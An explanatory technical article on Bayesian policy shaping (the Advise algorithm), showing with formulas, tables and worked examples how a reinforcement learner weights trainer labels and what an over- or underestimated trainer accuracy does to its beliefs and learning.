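# Wrong and estimated values of trainer accuracy in Bayesian policy shaping

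## How does Bayesian policy shaping use a trainer's labels?

Bayesian policy shaping trains a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error from numerical reward) with the help of a trainer, which can be a person, another program or a sensor. The trainer labels some of the agent's actions "right" or "wrong", and the agent treats each label as evidence about which action is best. It uses the labels to calculate a probability for every action, then multiplies each one by a probability it has calculated from reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues published the original algorithm, Advise, in *Policy Shaping* (2013).

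Trainers make mistakes, so Advise weights their labels using a consistency parameter C, the probability that a label agrees with the optimal action. At C = 1 every label is correct. At C = 0.5 labels are right only half the time and carry no information. Below 0.5 the trainer is wrong more often than right, and the labels become useful again if the agent reverses them.

### Learning from reward

In each state, a reinforcement learner chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Griffith and colleagues used two games, one of which was Pac-Man on a 5×5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The state there consists of Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and orientation, and which pellets remain. The actions are the four directions. The reward is +10 points for each pellet, −1 for each time step, +500 for clearing the board and −500 for losing the game. A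 policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the learner tries to find the policy that collects the most reward over time.

Many learning agents keep a table of Q-values. Each entry, Q(s,a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. After each move in Q-learning, the agent shifts Q(s,a) part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state.

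An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would settle too early on whatever happened to look good first. Boltzmann exploration avoids this by choosing actions at random, with better-looking actions more likely:

Pr(a) = e^(Q(s,a)/τ) / (the sum of e^(Q(s,b)/τ) over all actions b)

The temperature τ is a setting that controls how strongly the agent prefers actions with high Q-values. The resulting probabilities are the chances that the agent *chooses* each action, which need not match the chances that each action is best. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) used τ = 1.5, at which the agent picks the higher-valued action about 66% of the time. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues,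 2019) used τ = 0.1 on a different task. At that temperature, the agent would pick the higher-valued action more than 99.99% of the time, even though its evidence is the same.

Bayesian Q-learning comes closer to giving the actual probability that an action is best. Dearden, Friedman and Russell introduced it in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998). The agent keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value instead of a single number. The model assumes that the total reward following an action is normally distributed, with an unknown mean (the Q-value) and an unknown spread, and it represents the agent's beliefs about both with a four-parameter normal-gamma distribution. The distribution over an action's Q-value narrows as the agent tries the action more often. To choose an action, the agent can draw one value at random from each action's distribution and take the action with the highest draw.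 Its chance of picking an action then equals the probability it currently assigns to that action being best. Griffith and colleagues draw many such samples and use the share in which each action has the highest value as that action's probability in the experience policy, the half of Advise that comes from reward.

These probabilities are approximate too. Dearden and colleagues treat beliefs about different states and actions as independent, but acknowledge that this is likely to be false because a state's value depends on the values of the states that follow it. Griffith and colleagues found that the method explores too little, so they added an exploration parameter and tuned it by hand for each game.

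### A label as reward, or as a statement about the policy

The usual way to use a trainer's labels is reward shaping, which adds a bonus to the environment's reward for "right" and a penalty for "wrong", and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. But nobody knows how large the bonus should be. Griffith and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points and chose 100 for Pac-Man but 1 for Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. In Frogger, any higher value could trap the agent in endless loops.

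Another objection, made by Cederborg and colleagues, is that if labels are reward, the trainer must make them add up correctly over whole sequences of actions. An agent that makes a mistake and then repairs it with several good moves must lose more reward for the mistake than it gains for the repairs, or it will learn to make the mistake. Few people who press a "correct" button are doing that arithmetic, and they are more likely to be judging the move they have just seen.

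Advise takes the label in that second sense, as a statement about the policy: this action is, or is not, the best one here. No conversion into points takes place and the Q-values still come from the environment's reward alone. The labels act on the choice of action, and so affect the Q-values only indirectly, through what the agent goes on to experience. (Surveys have not agreed on this. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes Advise as reading labels directly as policy labels, while Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, file it under feedback as reward. The formula that Zhang and colleagues print has no reward in it, so the 2019 description seems the better one.)

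The argument for interpreting labels as Advise does, rather than as rewards, is clearer than the size of the gain. When a simulated trainer labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while reward shaping scored 0.54 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is Bayesian Q-learning without a trainer. With labels on half the actions and C = 0.8, Advise scored higher than reward shaping in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17), though the Pac-Man gap was well within the spread between runs. The comparison also somewhat favours Advise, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true C in each condition but tuned reward shaping on perfect labels and kept those settings when the labels got worse.

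### What Advise assumes about the trainer

Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer and that errors come from noise between what the trainer means and what the agent receives. This noise flips each label independently with probability 1−C, whether the trainer meant "right" or "wrong". C is the same in every state, stays constant over time, and is known to the agent.

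A second parameter, the feedback likelihood L, is the probability that the trainer labels a given action. Advise doesn't use it. An unlabelled action adds nothing to the evidence, so Advise treats silence as neither approval nor disapproval. When a label arrives, the agent applies it to the action it has just taken, so the method doesn't account for trainers who react a few moves late.

Independence is probably the assumption that people violate most easily. Cederborg and colleagues concede in a footnote that someone who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Advise nevertheless treats every label as independent evidence. With C = 0.8, five "right" labels on one action multiply the odds that it is optimal by 4^5, or 1,024. If all five repeat a single judgement, they provide only one label's worth of evidence, a factor of 4.

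### From labels to probabilities

The derivation starts with the optimality flag, a hidden yes-or-no variable that records whether an action is the best one in its state. Suppose the trainer has labelled action a "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If the flag is yes, the "right" labels are the correct ones, and the probability of this particular run of labels is C^r × (1−C)^w. If the flag is no, the "wrong" labels are correct and the probability is (1−C)^r × C^w. Dividing one by the other gives

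(C/(1−C))^(r−w)

Bayesian policy shaping reduces a trainer's labels to the net label count Δ = r−w, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Three "right" labels and one "wrong" label therefore count the same as two "right" labels alone.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a is optimal after seeing the labels are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. If the agent starts at even odds, the ratio is the whole answer, and turning it from odds into a probability gives the per-action form of the feedback policy:

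P(a is optimal, given its labels) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

In a game with four actions, the even odds amount to assuming that two actions are good in the average state. The calculation for each action ignores the labels on the others, so several actions can be optimal at once and the probabilities need not add up to 1.

Griffith and colleagues derive this form but run their experiments with another, which assumes that the trainer has exactly one optimal action in mind for each state. The question is then *which* action is best, and a label on one action bears on all of them. If a is the best action, its own labels follow the "yes" pattern above and every other action's labels follow the "no" pattern. Compare that with the case where b is best. The labels on any third action have the same probability either way and cancel, and what remains is

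odds of a against b = (C/(1−C))^(Δ(a)−Δ(b))

provided that the agent began with no preference between them. Griffith and colleagues write this as a weight for each action, C^Δ(a) multiplied by (1−C) to the power of the summed Δ of all the other actions. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write C^Δ(a) × (1−C)^(−Δ(a)). The two look different, but they differ only by a factor that is the same for every action in the state, so they agree once the agent rescales the weights to add up to 1.

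If the flags are assumed to be independent, conditioning the per-action probabilities on exactly one flag being yes gives the single-optimal-action form. The per-action form leaves out the evidence that the other actions are bad.

When C is above 0.5, the effect of labels depends on the form used. In the per-action form, an unlabelled action keeps a weight of 0.5 and no action's weight can exceed 1, so "right" labels can at most double an action's odds against an unlabelled alternative. "Wrong" labels can push its weight arbitrarily close to zero, so they can reduce those odds without limit. In the single-optimal-action form, each net "right" label multiplies the odds by C/(1−C) and each net "wrong" label divides them by the same amount, without limit in either direction.

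Which form is better depends on the trainer. When several moves are equally good, a trainer who approves of all of them breaks the assumption of a single optimum. Griffith and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by subtracting 10 points from the reward of every optimal action but one. This is possible in a test game but hardly an option elsewhere. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, instead based a neural-network version on the per-action form. Their simulated trainer approved of any action whose Q-value was within 2.5% of the best.

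### Combining the labels with experience

The agent now has a feedback policy from the labels and an experience policy from reward. Advise multiplies them, action by action, and rescales the products to add up to 1:

final policy ∝ feedback policy × experience policy

In states where the trainer has labelled no actions, the feedback policy gives every action the same probability, and the agent acts on experience alone. The labels' influence grows as they accumulate, so nobody has to set a schedule for it. Griffith and colleagues note that as long as L is above zero and C is not 0.5, the labels will eventually single out the optimal policy.

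Bayes' rule also justifies multiplying the two policies. Griffith and colleagues take this justification from *Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011), a technical note on merging the outputs of models that estimate the same thing from independent data. Strictly, the agent must also divide the product by its starting beliefs once, because each policy already includes them and multiplying counts them twice. Erskine and colleagues include this division explicitly. If the agent starts with no preference among the actions, the division changes every product by the same factor, and rescaling cancels that factor, so the formula works without the division.

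The product rule also requires the labels to be conditionally independent of the rewards the agent has seen, given whether the action is optimal. This holds for a trainer who knows the game and judges each move on its merits, but not for one who judges by results. Suppose Pac-Man makes a sound move and the ghost happens to turn and catch him. The agent records a loss of 500 points, and the trainer sees the same accident and presses "wrong". The product rule then counts the accident twice as evidence against the move.

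Overconfidence in either policy is also a problem. If the experience policy has settled too soon on b, at odds of 999 to 1, then labels that favour a by 16 to 1 still leave b with a probability of about 98%. To address this, Griffith and colleagues preferred to slow down Bayesian Q-learning with the hand-tuned exploration parameter rather than change how the two policies are combined.

An example shows how much the choice of form matters. A state has two actions, a and b. The trainer, with C = 0.8, has labelled action a "right" three times and "wrong" once, so Δ(a) = 2. The trainer has never labelled action b. Experience so far favours b over a, by 0.7 to 0.3.

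| | Per-action form | Single-optimal-action form |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback policy, a | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Feedback policy, b | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Product with experience, a | 0.94 × 0.3 = 0.28 | 0.94 × 0.3 = 0.28 |
| Product with experience, b | 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.06 × 0.7 = 0.04 |
| Final probability of a | 0.45 | 0.87 |

The labels give a the same weight in both columns, so the columns differ only in the weight they give b. In the per-action form, the trainer's labels for a don't affect b's weight, and the agent still leans towards b. If only one action can be best, strong evidence for a is equally strong evidence against b, and the agent switches to a. Given a single best action and no initial preference, 0.87 is the exact Bayesian answer. The 0.45 is harder to interpret because it is the probability that an action is *good* multiplied by the probability that it is *best*, then rescaled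 across actions. It works as a cautious rule for choosing, but it isn't the probability of any one event.

### Where the value of C comes from

Later work has used both forms, so results from one paper do not automatically carry over to another. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) uses the single-optimal-action form. All three had co-written work in 2019 that used the per-action form with the same product rule.

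| Work | Feedback policy | Source of experience policy | Value of C in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues (2013) | Single optimal action | Bayesian Q-learning | True value, except in one test |
| Cederborg and colleagues (2015) | Per action | Q-learning, Boltzmann exploration | 0.7, set by hand |
| Yamagata and colleagues (2019) | Per action | Q-learning, Boltzmann exploration | Estimated |
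| Yamagata and colleagues (2021) | Single optimal action | Q-learning | Estimated |
| Wei and colleagues | Per action | Deep Q-network, Boltzmann exploration | True value |
| Erskine and colleagues (2025) | Single optimal action | Q-learning, Boltzmann exploration | Estimated |

Those experiments could use the true value of C only because the trainer was a program. The experimenter writes down the optimal action for each state, or trains another agent to find it, and then sets C by flipping a chosen share of the labels. Cederborg and colleagues collected labels from 26 people and did not know C, so they assumed that a person is right 70% of the time.

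Measuring a person's C would require checking a sample of their labels against the optimal actions, but someone who already knew those actions would have little need for a trainer. In practice, the algorithm therefore replaces C in every formula above with an assumed consistency, Ĉ, which may differ from C. Griffith and colleagues tried a few wrong values of Ĉ in a single experiment and left estimating Ĉ during learning to future work.

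## What does a wrong value do to the agent's beliefs?

If the assumed consistency Ĉ is wrong, the agent overweights or underweights every label by the same factor in every state. If Ĉ and the true C lie on opposite sides of 0.5, the agent also reads the labels backwards. Both results follow from the feedback policy formulas for a single state.

### Every net label adds a fixed amount

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)), with natural logarithms here. It is zero when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. Each net "right" label multiplies an action's odds by Ĉ/(1−Ĉ), so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If the agent starts at even odds, the per-action form becomes

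log-odds that a is optimal = Δ(a) × log(Ĉ/(1−Ĉ))

In the single-optimal-action form, the log-odds of a against b are the same expression with Δ(a)−Δ(b) in place of Δ(a). Ĉ affects nothing except the size of the step. An agent that knew the true value would take steps of log(C/(1−C)), so an agent with the wrong value multiplies all its label evidence by

k = log(Ĉ/(1−Ĉ)) / log(C/(1−C))

The table shows the effect of a wrong value when the trainer's true C is 0.8. For the per-action form, the last three columns give the agent's probability that an action is optimal when that action's net label count is 1, 2 or 3.

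| Ĉ | Step per net label | k | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.386 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.201 | 0.145 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 (true) | 1.386 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.985 |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 2.12 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.9999 |

At Ĉ = 0.55, the agent gives labels 0.145 times their proper weight, so it needs about seven net labels to reach the belief that one should produce. At Ĉ = 0.95, it gives them 2.12 times their proper weight, so one net label changes its belief about as much as two should.

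The factor k applies to the labels only. In the single-optimal-action form, the agent's final belief is

final log-odds of a against b = k × (label log-odds at the true C) + (experience log-odds)

and a wrong Ĉ therefore shifts the balance between the trainer and the agent's own experience. Take the earlier example, in which action a has a net count of 2, action b has no labels, and experience favours b by 0.7 to 0.3. With the correct Ĉ of 0.8, the final probability of a is 0.87. With 0.55 it drops to 0.39 and the agent leans towards b, while with 0.95 it rises to 0.994. Where the agent has no experience yet, any Ĉ between 0.5 and 1 puts the actions in the same order. The error then only changes how often the agent tries the actions lower down.

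Statisticians sometimes apply a factor like k on purpose. They raise the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each hypothesis, to a power w to change how strongly the data move the beliefs. Jewson (2026) reviews this practice in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* and explains that a w below 1 leaves beliefs more spread out, while a w above 1 makes them more concentrated. A wrong Ĉ accidentally raises the likelihood of the labels to the power k. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) note in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that w = 1 makes the best use of the data if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, a power below 1 can protect against the error.

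This matters for Advise because its model of the trainer is often wrong. If five identical labels repeat a single judgement, as in the earlier example, each should get a fifth of its usual weight. For C = 0.8, a Ĉ of about 0.57 gives that weight, so a value that looks like a serious underestimate would produce the right beliefs. The numbers below assume that labels are independent, as Advise does.

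### Many labels

When the agent takes the best action, each label it receives is "right" with probability C and "wrong" with probability 1−C. On average, a label on the best action changes that action's log-odds by

(2C−1) × log(Ĉ/(1−Ĉ))

A label on any other action changes that action's log-odds by the same amount on average, but in the opposite direction. For C = 0.8, the average change per label is 0.83 with the correct Ĉ, 0.12 with Ĉ = 0.55 and 1.77 with Ĉ = 0.95. All three are positive, so with enough labels on the competing actions the agent settles on the right one, slowly with 0.55 and quickly with 0.95. The average is positive whenever C and Ĉ are on the same side of 0.5.

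This follows from a more general result. Jewson explains that Bayesian learning with a wrong model settles on the hypothesis closest to the process that produced the data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average penalty, in log-probability, for predicting with the wrong distribution). Advise considers only two hypotheses about each action. Either the action is optimal and "right" labels arrive at a rate of Ĉ, or it isn't and they arrive at a rate of 1−Ĉ. If Ĉ is 0.95 and "right" labels actually arrive 80% of the time, the prediction of 95% is much closer than the prediction of 5%, so the agent correctly concludes that the action is optimal even though neither prediction is accurate.

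Jewson also warns that collecting more data generally doesn't fix a wrong likelihood. Here, more labels do correct the agent's choice of action, but the log-odds from those labels are still k times what they should be, however many there are. This error stops mattering once both the correct belief and the distorted one are close to certainty.

If C and Ĉ are on opposite sides of 0.5, the average change has the wrong sign, and further labels make the agent's beliefs worse on average. For example, an agent with Ĉ = 0.8 and an inverted trainer whose C is 0.2 has k = −1, so it becomes as sure of the wrong conclusion as it should have been of the right one. It doesn't necessarily settle on the worst action, because an inverted trainer usually labels any wrong action "right". The agent tends to favour the wrong action that has received the most labels, and then takes it more often, which earns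 it still more labels. A trainer with C = 0.2 nevertheless provides as much information as one with C = 0.8, and Yamagata and colleagues got very similar results from the two in simulations where the agent estimated C.

When the agent has to guess C, the guarantee from Griffith and colleagues that labels eventually identify the optimal policy therefore also requires the guess to be on the same side of 0.5 as the true value.

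For a trainer who labels at random, k is undefined because the correct step is zero. Suppose such a trainer gives 100 labels to one action and the agent assumes Ĉ = 0.8. Δ then follows a random walk, and in about three cases out of four the agent ends up with odds of at least 256 to 1 for or against the action, even though the labels carry no information. Further labels can reverse this belief.

### The values 0.5 and 1

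At Ĉ = 0.5 the step is zero and the agent ignores its trainer. Values close to 0.5 have nearly the same effect. In their reply to the reviewers of the 2013 paper, Griffith and colleagues describe this as a merit because a trainer known to be unreliable barely changes what the agent does, but it is a merit only if the trainer really is unreliable.

At the other end, the step grows without limit as Ĉ approaches 1. An agent with Ĉ = 1 believes that labels are never wrong, so a single net label makes it certain whether an action is optimal. Multiplying by the experience policy makes this worse, because an action with a feedback weight of zero keeps a final probability of zero no matter how much reward it yields.

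The formulas can also break down at this value. In the per-action form, a net "wrong" label means raising zero to the power of −1, which is a division by zero. The single-optimal-action form can be written in two ways, which agree for every Ĉ strictly between 0 and 1 but fail on different labels here. The version that Erskine and colleagues use divides by zero at the first net "right" label. Griffith and colleagues' version handles that label but fails on a net "wrong" one. It also fails if two of three actions have one "right" label each, because all three weights are then zero and the agent can't rescale them to add up to 1.

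If Ĉ = 1, the agent assumes that labels are never wrong. Bayes' rule is then undefined when a trainer labels an action "right" and later labels it "wrong", because the agent gives that pair of labels zero probability. In the formulas, the two labels cancel and the odds return to even, which hides the contradiction. Griffith and colleagues define C as strictly between 0 and 1, so a program that runs with Ĉ = 1, as theirs did in one test, has to handle the limits separately or substitute a value just below 1. Even with Ĉ = 0.999, one net label multiplies the odds by 999.

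### Few labels

Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when labels are very infrequent. This happens because the majority of a small number of labels is often wrong, yet an agent with an inflated Ĉ is close to certain after the first label. With C = 0.8, the majority is wrong with probability 0.2 after one label, 0.104 after three and 0.058 after five.

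The table of beliefs shows the same thing. At a net count of 1, the correct probability is 0.80 and the agent with Ĉ = 0.95 assigns 0.95, a difference of 15 percentage points. At a net count of 3, the difference is less than two points, even though the error in the log-odds has tripled, because both probabilities are close to 1.

Log loss lets us compare overestimates with underestimates. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to whatever turned out to be true, measured in nats, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Suppose the agent starts at even odds on whether an action is optimal and then receives one label from a trainer with C = 0.8. Its expected log loss is 0.500 nats with the correct Ĉ, 0.638 with Ĉ = 0.55, and 0.640 with Ĉ = 0.95. The underestimate therefore adds about 0.138 nats and the overestimate about 0.140, which is practically the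 same.

With Ĉ = 1 the expected loss is infinite, because one label in five is wrong and after a wrong label the agent gives the truth a probability of zero. Jewson cites this property of the log score as the reason ordinary Bayesian inference is so sensitive to events to which the model assigns almost no probability.

These figures are also the excess cost per label of predicting whether the label will be correct, for as long as labels keep coming. They don't simply add up in the agent's belief about the action, because the labels there build on one another. For that belief, the costs of the two errors move apart:

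| Labels on the action | Probability of a wrong majority | Excess log loss, Ĉ = 0.55 | Excess log loss, Ĉ = 0.95 | Excess log loss, Ĉ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.138 | 0.140 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.257 | 0.097 | infinite |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.288 | 0.061 | infinite |

The underestimate does more harm over this range, because the evidence grows stronger and the agent keeps discounting it. The overestimate does less harm, because the agent's confidence is increasingly likely to be justified. After five labels, though, about 95% of the total log loss at Ĉ = 0.95 comes from the 5.8% of cases in which most of the labels are wrong. In a game with many states, those cases are states where the agent is confident in a wrong belief.

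Log loss measures the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, but the agent's goal in a game is to score points. How many points it loses because of a wrong belief depends on what it does next, which depends on the formula it uses.

### Overconfidence in the two forms

An inflated Ĉ affects the two forms of the feedback policy very differently. The table gives an action's odds against a single unlabelled alternative, before the agent has any experience. Odds of 1 mean no preference.

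| Labels on the action | Per-action, Ĉ = 0.8 | Per-action, Ĉ = 0.95 | Single optimum, Ĉ = 0.8 | Single optimum, Ĉ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two net "right" | 1.88 | 1.99 | 16 | 361 |
| One net "right" | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4 | 19 |
| One net "wrong" | 1/2.5 | 1/10 | 1/4 | 1/19 |
| Two net "wrong" | 1/8.5 | 1/181 | 1/16 | 1/361 |

In the per-action form, raising Ĉ from 0.8 to 0.95 barely changes the effect of "right" labels, which can at most double an action's odds. "Wrong" labels have no such limit. Two of them leave an action with odds of 1 to 8.5 when Ĉ is 0.8, the correct value, and 1 to 181 when it is 0.95. An agent that uses this form is therefore much more vulnerable to mistaken "wrong" labels than to mistaken "right" ones.

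In the single-optimal-action form, a mistaken yes to a bad action is also a mistaken no to the best one, since "a yes to one action is a no to other actions", as Griffith and colleagues put it. Suppose there are four actions and the trainer wrongly labels a bad one "right". Before any experience, the best action's probability falls from 25% to 14% if Ĉ is the correct 0.8, and to 4.5% if Ĉ is 0.95. In the per-action form, it would fall only to 22% and 20%, respectively.

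### Why a suppressed action is slow to recover

A wrong belief does harm mainly because it makes the agent collect less of the evidence that could correct it. The agent receives labels and rewards only for actions it takes, and it takes an action less often once it believes the action is bad. With two actions and no experience, one false "wrong" label on the better action leaves it with a 1 in 5 chance of selection at Ĉ = 0.8 and a 1 in 20 chance at 0.95. After two such labels, the chances are 1 in 17 and 1 in 362. If the trainer labels half of the actions taken, and nothing else changes in the meantime, the next label on the better action arrives after an average of 34 visits to the state at Ĉ = 0.8 and 724 at 0.95.

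Psychologists and organisation theorists call this pattern the hot stove effect. A learner who overrates an option tries it again and discovers the mistake, but one who underrates it tries it less often and has fewer chances to correct the estimate. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias arises even if the learner keeps sampling the option. In its example, payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples the option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. The bias grows with the difference between the two follow-up sample sizes, and an inflated Ĉ widens this kind of difference. The bias fades as samples accumulate.

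An Advise agent can escape the loop that traps Denrell's learners, because the trainer labels the inferior action b while the agent is taking it. With C = 0.8, four out of five of those labels are "wrong". In either form, these labels count against b and so raise the better action relative to it. If labels are frequent, a false label on the better action may do damage for only a few visits. If the trainer labels one action in a hundred, the agent waits 100 visits on average for its next label, which may also be false. This delay is a second reason, besides the unreliable majority, why Griffith and colleagues' warning concerns infrequent labels.

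An inflated Ĉ can also lead an agent to stop requesting labels it still needs. Erskine and colleagues' agent asks the trainer only about the actions on which its beliefs are most uncertain, which saves effort when those beliefs are sound. But when Ĉ is too high, one or two labels for an action make the agent look certain about it, and the agent asks about other actions instead.

### When does the agent's own learning correct the error?

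Once labels stop, only reward can raise the probability of a suppressed action. The feedback policy then serves as the agent's prior, its belief before learning from reward. If the agent chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, it is using Thompson sampling, and theorists have worked out how much a bad prior worsens its performance.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied a single state with two actions and two possible models of the actions' rewards. They measured regret, the total reward that an agent loses by not always taking the best action. If the prior gives the true model a small probability p, the worst-case regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √(T/p). In the worst case, one action gives the same reward under both models, so the agent can learn only by taking the other, which its prior leads it to avoid. One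 false "wrong" label lowers p to 0.2 if Ĉ = 0.8 and to 0.05 if Ĉ = 0.95, so the worst-case regret is twice as large at 0.95. After two false labels, it is 4.6 times as large.

The square root means that the average loss per round shrinks as T grows, so the agent eventually recovers. In a worked example in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), the loss per round does not shrink, but the two results are compatible. The safe options in the example give an average reward of 1/2, and each risky option gives either 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability. The agent's prior gives the good outcome a probability of only 1/T², so its chance of trying a risky option in T rounds is of order 1/T. With p = 1/T², Liu and Li's formula gives a regret that grows as T^1.5, which is more than the agent could lose in T rounds, so the formula does not guarantee recovery in this case.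 *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) warns generally of the same sensitivity to priors that rate the best action too low.

As a rough rule, the agent needs more than 1/p visits to a state before it can count on recovering. For two net false labels, 1/p is 17 at Ĉ = 0.8 and 362 at Ĉ = 0.95. For four, it is 257 and about 130,000 at the same two values. Griffith and colleagues' main experiments lasted 300 games, so in a state that comes up about once a game, the agent could recover from two false labels at the correct value of 0.8 but probably not at 0.95. Such states are not rare, because two labels on the best action are both wrong 4% of the time when C = 0.8. Griffith and colleagues also built a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states. If the best action in each state received two labels, both would be wrong in more than 1,300 states.

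The rule comes from a one-state problem, and in a full game the source of the experience policy also matters. With Bayesian Q-learning, the probability that the worse action is best can fall towards zero as evidence accumulates, so the experience log-odds can grow without limit. They can then outweigh any fixed set of labels, as long as Ĉ is below 1 and the agent keeps trying both actions. If labels keep arriving and the agent reads them backwards, experience may not outweigh them, because the false evidence also grows.

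In Boltzmann exploration, the log-odds for a against b are (Q(a)−Q(b))/τ, and they stop growing once the Q-values are accurate. At the temperature of 1.5 that Cederborg and colleagues used, a true advantage of 10 points gives log-odds of 6.7. With Ĉ = 0.95, that is enough to outweigh two net "wrong" labels but not three, in either form of the feedback policy. An advantage of 1 point gives log-odds of 0.67, too little to outweigh even one label at the correct value of 0.8.

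The Q-values can still be right, because Q-learning estimates each action's value regardless of which action the agent prefers, as long as the agent keeps trying them all. In Cederborg and colleagues' experiments, the labels were complete before learning began and never changed, while the Q-values kept improving. An agent in that position could recover by dropping the labels at the end and acting on its Q-values alone. If it kept multiplying the two policies, it could still choose the wrong action most of the time, even though its Q-values were accurate.

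## Is it better to guess too high or too low?

A designer who fixes Ĉ in advance will usually miss the true C, and researchers disagree about which way to err. Griffith and colleagues recommend slightly overestimating the trainer's reliability. Researchers studying a closely related problem, learning a person's goals from noisy choices, recommend an underestimate. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the agents turn beliefs into actions and whether they have other evidence to correct a mistake.

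### The 2013 sensitivity test

Griffith and colleagues tested wrong accuracy estimates on the small versions of their two games, the 5×5 Pac-Man grid and a 4×4 Frogger grid with two cars and two water hazards. A simulated trainer labelled half of the agent's actions (L = 0.5) and was right 80% of the time (C = 0.8). The agent assumed an accuracy (Ĉ) of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. For each value, they averaged 500 runs of 300 games.

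With Ĉ = 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as Bayesian Q-learning without a trainer. This fits the log-odds scaling, which at that value gives each label only about 15% of its proper weight. With Ĉ = 1.0, the agent learned faster than with the true value in both games. The results appear only as learning curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state, but Griffith and colleagues write in a shorter version of the paper that the overestimate "slightly boosted" learning.

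Griffith and colleagues warn against overestimates when labels are infrequent, yet they advise using the "closest overestimate" of the true value. That advice seems to have come from a reviewer, who suggested almost the same words, and they replied that they had made the reviewers' minor changes to the text. The shorter version recommends a value as close to the truth as possible. The same reviewer also asked for tests with labels on fewer than 1% of actions, but the published experiments go no lower than 10%. The sensitivity test used only 50%, so the warning about infrequent labels is plausible but was not tested.

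The test is weak evidence for the advice. It includes only one wrong value on each side of the true one. The low value is a severe underestimate, whereas a milder one of 0.7 would have kept 61% of each label's weight. The high value is the most extreme possible. Nothing in the results favours a close overestimate over a distant one, and the curves alone would support trusting the trainer completely.

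It is also unclear how the agent behind the Ĉ = 1.0 curve chose its actions, because Griffith and colleagues do not explain how their program handled the zero probabilities. If the program took the limit as Ĉ approaches 1, the agent chose the action with the highest net label count and used experience only to break ties. If it substituted a value such as 0.999, enough experience could still outweigh the labels.

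### Why did the overestimate win?

Griffith and colleagues don't explain the result. Several explanations fit it, but nobody seems to have tested them.

The explanation that needs the fewest assumptions is how the agent chooses actions. Advise takes each action with the probability the final policy gives it, so an agent that gives an action an 80% chance of being best takes it only 80% of the time. Suppose one of two actions is best, the agent has no useful experience, and a trainer with accuracy C = 0.8 has given one label. An agent with the correct Ĉ of 0.8 picks the better action with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An agent with Ĉ = 1 always follows the label, so it picks the better action with probability 0.8. The table extends this example to more labels, with Ĉ = 1 taken as a limit.

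| Ĉ | Chance of the better action after 1 label | After 3 labels | After 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 (true) | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A higher Ĉ gives a better next move in every column. The correct value produces the most accurate beliefs, but an agent that samples from those beliefs sometimes takes actions it considers inferior. These exploratory moves help only if the agent learns something it can use later. The learning curves cover just 300 games and include the performance lost to exploration from the first game on.

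Overconfidence slows recovery from false labels, but frequent labels probably kept the delay short. The small Frogger game has at most 256 states (16 squares for the frog and four positions for each of the two cars). If a game lasts ten moves and half of them are labelled, 300 games produce about 1,500 labels, or six per state on average, with many more in the states where games begin. Suppose a false "right" label puts a bad action one label ahead of the other actions, which have no labels. At Ĉ = 1, the agent keeps taking the bad action until its net count returns to zero, which requires 1.7 more labels on average because four in five of them are "wrong". That takes about three visits to the state if half of the agent's moves are labelled, but 167 visits if only 1% are, which is more than half the run for a state that comes up once a game.

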